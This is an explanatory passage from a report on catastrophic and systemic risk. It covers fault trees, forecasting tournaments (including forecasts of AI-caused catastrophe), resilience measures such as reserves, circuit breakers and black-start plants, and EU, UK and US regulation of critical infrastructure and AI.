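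Suppose a hospital loses all power if the grid is down for a week and its backup generator fails. A week-long outage has a 1% chance each year. The generator has a 2% chance of not starting and a 3% chance of running out of fuel, so it fails about 4.9% of the time. Multiplying 1% by 4.9% gives a total loss of power about once in 2,000 years.

The calculation treats the fuel shortage as independent of the outage. If a week without electricity also stops the fuel depot's pumps, the chance of running out might be 50%. The generator would then fail in 51% of such outages, and the hospital would lose power about once in 200 years. An engineer who knows about the depot can correct the tree, but it will still omit any interaction that nobody has imagined. Perrow thought that such an interaction had occurred at Three Mile Island.

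### Mapping and simulating dependence

Dependency mapping starts with an inventory of what each organisation needs and how long it can manage without each item. Analysts draw the links, remove one part and trace what else stops. If they also know the capacities and operating rules, they can simulate the failure over time. The analysis can reveal suppliers or sites whose loss would affect many others.

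For a chapter in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Lara Mani and two colleagues plotted active volcanoes alongside places where much of the world's manufacturing or transport is concentrated. They concluded that even a fairly small eruption could cause global harm in the wrong place. The UN survey's entry on volcanoes focused instead on the gases from very large eruptions. Mani worked on both projects, so the difference in focus comes largely from the method.

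The main weakness of a dependency map is usually that links are missing. Firms often keep their suppliers secret or don't know who supplies those suppliers, as was the case with the carmakers whose paint all depended on one pigment factory. A simulation can also have the wrong rules for how failures spread. When Korkali and colleagues applied two sets of rules to the same Polish grid, greater coupling made the grid more robust under one set and less robust under the other.

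### Stress tests and exercises

A stress test applies a severe but plausible scenario to an existing system. For example, bank regulators calculate whether each bank would remain solvent in a deep recession. The result is a pass or a shortfall, sometimes with a list of repairs.

A system can fail even if each of its members passes a test on its own. Suppose ten banks each plan to survive a crisis by selling $5 billion of bonds in a week, and the market can absorb $20 billion. Any one bank's plan would work, but together they would try to sell $50 billion. Prices would fall, and each sale would weaken the other nine banks. A regulator has to test the banks together to find this problem.

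Exercises test people as well as equipment, but the problems they reveal can go unfixed, and their scenarios can be wrong in ways that matter. In 2016 British officials simulated an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. Many of the weaknesses remained in 2020, when the country faced a coronavirus pandemic rather than an influenza one.

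The script may also be wrong about how the public will behave. In an introduction to disaster research for forecasters, Nathaniel Cooke writes that governments have often justified emergency powers by predicting mass panic and disorder, and that researchers have found those fears baseless. Such fears are not always baseless, since there was looting in New York in 1977, but people in Spain and Portugal stayed calm in 2025. Officials who rehearse only for riots may overlook the neighbours who would check on people with home ventilators.

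### Forecasts of catastrophe

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for precisely defined events, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. It ran from June to October and had 172 questions, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

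The blog post *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) reports that the superforecasters gave a 9% chance that, by 2100, some event would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. They gave a 1% chance of extinction, defined as a population of 5,000 or fewer, while the experts gave 6%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

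By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated the cost of green hydrogen. Overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did no better than two simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

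These scores do not show whose view of extinction is better, because accuracy on the short-range questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-range risks. Scoring also works poorly for rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says zero. There is a 90% chance that a decade will pass without the disaster, in which case the forecaster who said zero will score better.

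The institute now surveys a standing panel on AI, which had 339 experts when it announced the panel in November 2025. As *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first and the eighth surveys. The ninth, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophe under different assumptions about how fast AI would improve by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these results for the median expert:

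| Event | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Any cause does so, by 2100 | Not reported | 15% |

The 15% is higher than the superforecasters' 9% in 2022, but it comes from different people and assumes rapid progress, so it does not show that opinion has shifted. The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths (one sixteen-millionth of the 10% threshold) or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

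The panel may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In the eighth survey, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The wording of questions can also cause problems. After the institute published *Introducing LEAP*, its first account of the panel, a reader found an error in how it presented a question about the panel's own future judgement, and the institute revised the account.

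### Slower recovery from small shocks

The slowing recovery that Scheffer's team found in the Pueblo societies could also serve as a warning that a grid or market is losing resilience. Analysts need frequent measurements over a long period to detect it. They calculate how much of each disturbance remains at the next measurement and watch whether that share rises.

If half of a disturbance remains after each step, 3% is left after five steps, compared with 59% if 90% remains after each step. Slower fading also makes fluctuations larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. For disturbances of the same average size, the variance, a measure of how widely the system swings, is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), where a is the share that remains after each step. It is about four times as large when a is 0.9 as when a is 0.5.

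This method warns only of a gradual approach to a threshold. It would not predict a solar storm, and a cascade as fast as the Iberian one would leave no time to act on a warning. Automatic controls can hide the slowing by correcting every disturbance until they run out of capacity. Rougher weather can also cause false alarms, because it too makes fluctuations grow. For most social hazards, though not financial shocks, UNDRR and ISC found no clear sign that would identify a trigger shortly beforehand.

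### What a safe record can show

When no warning appears, people often rely on the fact that nothing terrible has happened so far. Suppose a certain failure has not occurred in 50 years, and its annual probability p has stayed the same throughout, with each year independent of the others. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

At 95% confidence, 50 years without a failure are compatible with an annual risk anywhere from close to zero to about 6%, or one failure every 17 years on average. Dividing three by the number of safe years gives the approximate upper limit, so it would take about 300 safe years to rule out a risk above 1% and 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

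More cases help if they are independent. A hundred countries with 50 safe years each provide 5,000 country-years, which lowers the limit to 0.06% for a failure confined to one country. For a failure that would strike all the countries together, we still have only 50 years of evidence. Even those years may be a poor guide because the systems have changed. In 1976, for example, no AI agents traded on the power grid. The record also could not include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it.

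Average death tolls from past records can understate the risk of rare disasters. Suppose power failures kill ten people in an ordinary year, but each year there is also a one-in-200 chance of a disaster that kills 100,000. The long-run average is 510 deaths a year, but a 50-year record has a 78% chance of containing no such disaster, in which case its average would be ten.

### Deep uncertainty

Under deep uncertainty, people do not agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities, and they may also disagree about how the system works. In the 2022 tournament, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Taking the median gives a single figure but does not resolve the disagreement.

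Planners who don't know which danger is coming can look for measures that work tolerably well in many possible futures. Suppose a grid company can buy a device that would prevent 100 units of damage, but only in a solar storm, or for the same price a stock of spare transformers that would prevent 60 units after a solar storm, sabotage or a war. The device is better if the company is sure the danger is a storm, but the transformers are the safer choice if it has little idea which of the three to expect. Planners still have to choose which futures to consider, so they will leave out any danger they haven't thought of.

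### Numbers or scenarios

Supporters of numerical forecasts argue that words hide disagreement. Two advisers may both call a collapse "unlikely" when one means 1% and the other 20%, and neither will discover the difference until they give numbers. Numbers also let a government compare dangers and check its advisers' records.

Cooke thinks this habit encourages people to treat catastrophes as chance events that affect everyone alike. In his example, climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation lead a group of terrorists to release engineered diseases, which kill everyone because governments respond badly. A forecaster could classify this as a biotechnology risk, but that label would hide most of the points where someone could have intervened. He favours tracing vulnerability from unsafe conditions, such as a badly built clinic, back to the pressures that produced them, and then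 to root causes in politics and the economy.

Beard and Hobson also prefer exploring many futures to forecasting the most likely one. People often ask them what to worry about most, which assumes that humanity can survive only by predicting exactly which catastrophe will come. A chapter in their book reviews the methods for quantifying existential hazards, finds faults in all of them, and recommends using several openly.

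A planner who avoids numbers still makes an implicit judgment about probability. Spending $1 million to prevent a $1 billion loss pays off on average only if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 0.1 percentage points. A rough estimate can be enough, because the planner may be confident that the reduction exceeds this threshold without knowing whether it is one point or ten. The 2026 survey combined the two approaches by asking for probabilities within scenarios, and the probabilities given for 2030 differed more than tenfold between slow and rapid AI progress.

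The records available largely determine whether it is more useful to forecast failures or to assess how well a system would cope with them. An electricity company has seen enough transformers fail to forecast how many it will lose in an ordinary year. It has no such record for a storm that destroys hundreds at once, but it can still count its spares, ask how long factories would take to build more, and measure how many hours its substations would run on batteries.

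## How coupled systems can be governed

An electricity company that finds it has too few spare transformers still has to pay for more. A government can require the company to buy them, share the cost, or keep a shared reserve. Remedies like these act at different points between a local fault and a lasting collapse, so grain stores, which feed people, can't replace circuit breakers, which help stop a fault from spreading through a power grid.

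### Buffers and isolation

Buffers delay the spread of a shortage from one place to another. Oil importers that belong to the International Energy Agency (IEA) must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country with net imports of a million barrels a day therefore needs at least 90 million barrels, which cost $7.2 billion at $80 a barrel. Borrowing that money at 3% costs $216 million a year, not counting spending on tanks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, IEA members agreed to release about 180 million barrels, and the US Treasury estimated that these releases lowered American petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. This is good evidence that stocks soften a shock while most oil is still flowing, but it is little evidence of how much they would help in a collapse that also stopped refineries and lorries.

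Isolating the parts of a system stops a failure in one from reaching the next, or gives people time to act before it does. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day, again at 13%, and until the next day at 20%. The 7% halt occurred four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. These halts, known as circuit breakers, cost little to run, but badly chosen thresholds can speed up the fall they are meant to stop. In China, from 4 January 2016, a 5% fall stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The limits were so close that investors who had seen the first halt had reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

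### Different designs and manual fallbacks

Diversity, which means using backups of a different design, helps prevent common-cause failures. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days because both of its circuit breakers stuck. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. Since 1984, the US nuclear regulator has required plants like Salem to have backup equipment of a different design that starts emergency cooling even if the main shutdown system fails. The drawback is that each plant has to buy, test and understand a second design.

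Separate designs are less independent than they look. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without consulting one another. In a million tests, programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. A company that pays for three versions of its software may therefore get much less than three times the protection.

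Buying from rival suppliers may not help either. Manheim cites Spectre, a family of security flaws in processors that used the same technique for guessing which instructions a program would need next. He also notes that good programming practice usually reduces diversity. Programmers replace duplicate functions with a single shared one, which makes software easier to maintain and probably reduces errors. But any remaining error then affects every part of the software that uses the function.

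Manual fallbacks keep a service going when its controls fail. In December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within hours. The attack helped inspire a 2019 American law, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which authorised $10 million for a pilot programme on protecting the grid with simpler devices, including manually operated ones. Continuing to employ and train people who can use such devices is harder than buying them.

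### Restart plans, reserves and limits on hazards

Restart plans shorten failures that buffers and isolation do not prevent. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours of a total shutdown, and all demand within five days. In PJM, a grid that serves about 65 million people in the eastern United States, customers pay roughly $70 million a year, or just over a dollar per person, to maintain black-start plants, which can start without power from the grid. The recovery of Spain and Portugal from their 2025 blackout is the best recent evidence that such plants work, though some first restart attempts failed, and recovery was easier because the equipment was undamaged.

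Food reserves can reduce deaths after a long disruption has begun. Swiss law requires importers to hold three to four months' supply of staples such as wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil. The compulsory stocks, which also include fuel and medicines, have cost roughly 10 to 15 francs per person a year. The government released some of the fuel in 2018, when low water on the Rhine held up deliveries. The food stocks would carry Switzerland through a very long blackout, but not through the years of low harvests that would follow a large nuclear war.

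The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, helps protect the ability to farm after a catastrophe. It cost about $9 million to build and holds duplicates from seed collections around the world. When the Syrian war cut researchers off from their collection near Aleppo, they withdrew their duplicates in 2015, grew new plants elsewhere and later returned fresh seed to the vault. This was a real test of the vault, but it was easier than recovering from a global catastrophe because the researchers could still use aircraft, money and farms in other countries.

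Limits on hazards act at the start of the chain of events that leads to a catastrophe. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel for about $17 billion. The programme permanently removed material that could have been used in a war, or been lost or stolen if the state collapsed. It is much harder to establish whether the programme made war less likely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

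### Present laws and proposals

| Measure | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Disruption of essential services in 11 sectors | In force, with some countries late |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity in 18 sectors | In force, with some countries late |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Technology failures in finance | Has applied since January 2025 |
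| EU AI Act | Includes special duties for the most capable general-purpose AI models | Those duties have applied since August 2025 |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Federal assessment and planning | Law since December 2022, first assessment published in 2024 |
| UN Pact for the Future | Includes the response to complex global shocks | Adopted in 2024, not legally binding |
| Manchester Compact | Advanced AI | British proposal without an agreed text |

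*Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), usually called the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, comes closest to regulating dependence itself. EU governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, meaning organisations whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. They must consider how far other sectors depend on that service and whether users have an alternative. Each critical entity then assesses its own risks, takes measures such as finding alternative suppliers, and reports serious incidents within 24 hours.

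Progress has been slow. In September 2025, Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported that most governments had yet to implement the directive. *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline* (Teige, 2026) reported that Denmark was still identifying its critical entities almost four months after the deadline. Implementation of the parallel NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity has also lagged. In July, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reported that the European Commission had decided to take Ireland to court for failing to implement it.

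DORA goes further than the two directives because it covers suppliers that many firms share. Banks and insurers must keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier. European financial supervisors can inspect the suppliers that matter most to the financial sector. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

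The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a large effect on the EU's market, public health, safety or society that can spread through the products built on them. This is narrower than the risk that a whole system fails. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users. Developers must test these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If 40 water companies relied on one small forecasting model, their shared weakness could fall outside these rules, because the rules start from the model's capabilities rather than from what depends on it.

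The American law is mainly about assessment. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and requires a new assessment at least every ten years. It also requires a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. The first assessment, by the RAND Corporation, covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI. This selection largely followed the law's minimum list of hazards, which has no separate entry for a failure that spreads through infrastructure. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

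UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" that would bring governments, companies and agencies together whenever a shock crossed several sectors and regions. Member states worried about duplication and their sovereignty. In the Pact for the Future, they asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within existing powers.

### The Manchester Compact

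The newest of these measures is Britain's proposal, which Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced on 30 November 2026. It calls for agreement on four principles. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises them: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts must be able to check their work; and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

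Burnham told members of parliament that the principles were meant to start a conversation, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies. He also quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

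Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027. Its summit is on 27 and 28 November, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), so negotiators have about a year to reach an international agreement on AI regulation. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Britain will seek the agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

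The four principles mostly concern AI systems and their developers. Quick incident reports could warn thousands of users about a shared fault, but a hospital would still need a way to work with its model switched off. A separate British bill, which parliament has yet to pass, would come closer to addressing that need by tightening cybersecurity rules for health, energy and water services and extending them to data centres. It covers attacks and cyber incidents, so it would not by itself ensure that staff could work without AI.

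### Risks that nobody owns

Suppose one cloud company stores data for a bank and a hospital. European financial supervisors can inspect the company because banks depend on it. The hospital answers to a national authority under other rules, and the financial supervisors have no duty to consider how an outage would affect patients. Both authorities could do their jobs well without anyone calculating the effect of the bank and the hospital losing service on the same day.

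Regulation also leaves gaps across borders. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the European Commission can send an advisory mission to an organisation that provides an essential service in at least six EU countries, but the mission has no power over a chip factory in Taiwan. In the hypothetical four-month blackout, the electricity regulators would have no duty to farmers abroad who relied on fertiliser from the affected countries, and those farmers' governments would have no say over the spare transformers.

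World Trade Organization rules would not stop governments from banning food exports, because they allow a country to restrict exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage at home. A country that does so should give notice and consider importers' needs, but it does not have to keep selling. In 2022 members agreed not to restrict food that the UN's World Food Programme buys for humanitarian aid, but those purchases are only a small share of trade.

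Finance comes closer to having one body responsible for risks across the whole system. Governments set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to look for dangers that cross borders and to coordinate national regulators. It covers only finance and cannot compel its members to act, but no equivalent body tracks how a failure in electricity could spread to fertiliser and then to food.

### What the diagnosis changes

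Bostrom's and Manheim's hypotheses lead to different policies because they identify different sources of danger. If one invention could let a small group destroy civilisation, failing to stop a single group might be enough. Bostrom therefore argues that safety would then require extremely effective preventive policing and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. In one thought experiment, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He presents such measures as something some vulnerabilities would require, but does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers overall.

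Policing would not remove the fragility Manheim describes, so he wants governments and funders to invest in technologies that increase resilience, and to ask how every other technology might fail and what else would fail with it. He and Bostrom still agree on a good deal. Manheim thinks that effective global governance and limits on technological development could also reduce fragility, and Bostrom wants protective technologies to be developed before the dangerous ones.

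How much surveillance would help depends on how much of the risk comes from deliberate attacks. Suppose the chance of civilisation's destruction is 0.2% a year, and surveillance would prevent nine in ten deliberate attacks. If half of the risk comes from such attacks, surveillance lowers the total to 0.11% a year. If only a tenth does, the total falls to 0.182%, and spending on spare parts and alternative suppliers might reduce the risk more.

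Manheim regards resilience as a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so firms buy too little. The firm in the earlier example refuses a $300,000 safeguard that is worth $100,000 to it and $1 million to society. A government could require the safeguard or offer a subsidy of just over $200,000, and society would still gain $700,000. Making the firm liable for the harm would work less well, because a bankrupt firm could not pay the $90 million that its failure would cost others. The same problem weakens liability for any catastrophe whose damages exceed the assets of the company that causes it.

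### Whether resilience is worth its cost

Keeping slack in a system takes money and workers from other uses. A poor country that fills its grain stores may have less to spend on clinics, and if many countries buy grain during a shortage, they raise the price for everyone.

The evidence favours spending on protection against ordinary disasters. The US National Institute of Building Sciences estimated in 2019 that federal grants to reduce damage from hazards such as floods, wind and earthquakes saved $6 for every $1 spent. Nobody has a comparable figure for global catastrophe. Supporters of preparing for one can start with measures that would pay for themselves in smaller emergencies, and governments can buy grain for reserves after good harvests, when it is cheap.

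Manheim warns that if safety spending makes failures rarer, people may overlook growing complexity. Deliberate tests can partly address this by exposing hidden dependencies. The video company Netflix runs software that randomly shuts down its own servers during working hours, when engineers are there to find and fix such problems. A grid operator cannot black out a city as a test, but it can practice starting the plants that would restore power after a blackout, and hold drills with its communications switched off.

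### Whether central control creates new dangers

A global authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also be a single point of failure. If a tyrant or a destructive ideology captured it, there might be no outside state left to resist or to show that another way of governing worked. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. Hobson and Corry (2023) object in *Existential security* that his reasoning leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance" and to policing people before they have done anything. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

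Liu and colleagues show how a surveillance tool could reduce one risk and raise two others. AI that searches for people engineering a pandemic could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. If the AI could also locate hidden nuclear weapons, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be quicker to use its own.

States can cooperate without creating a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects civilian nuclear sites in most countries without governing them. But this approach can fail, as it did when North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later. Even one such failure might be too many if a single state could cause a catastrophe. It would matter much less for most problems of fragility, because one country's refusal to hold spare transformers does not stop its neighbours from holding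 theirs.

### Easy fixes and complicated rules

Governments may choose a simple measure over a harder reform because it lets them look active, which Liu and colleagues call "symbolic action". For example, after a cold spell caused blackouts in February 2011, Texas had its regulator review power companies' plans for cold weather but did not require the companies to protect their plants. A much worse freeze in February 2021 killed 246 people by the state's count. Texas then made protection against cold compulsory, and its grid got through a severe cold spell in January 2024 without planned blackouts, though new solar plants and batteries also helped.

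Reviewing the plans was sensible, but the review needed a deadline for repairs and a penalty for missing it. A government can attach both to an easy first step, so the example is not an argument against taking such steps.

New oversight also adds complexity. A single cyberattack on a European company may require reports under several laws, each with its own form and deadline, while the same staff try to restore the service. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) marks the changes that the Commission proposed to the resilience directive in November 2025. They were part of a package that would let companies report incidents under several laws through one entry point. This would save time, but the entry point would need a backup for times when many companies had to report at once.

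Detailed rules can also make organizations more alike, for example by leading every hospital to buy the one security product a regulator has approved. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that fixed rules are a poor fit for AI because its uses vary widely and change fast. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires each firm to study its own risks, plan for them and maintain human oversight. The EU's resilience directive takes a similar approach.

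Flexible plans still depend on people paying attention. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was, and the person meant to supervise it was reportedly watching television on her phone. Plans made separately can also conflict, as when ten banks all intend to sell the same bonds. A regulator therefore has to compare the plans, which makes this approach somewhat less simple.

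Removing a dependency can be better than supervising it. Girard and colleagues think individuals can do little alone to reverse digital complexity, and that simplification is more likely to succeed if users and other groups develop alternatives from the bottom up. Their work grew partly out of a student project that ran a web server on a salvaged smartphone powered by solar panels. A town could use a similar server to publish emergency notices while a data centre was down, but a hospital could not run its patient records on one.
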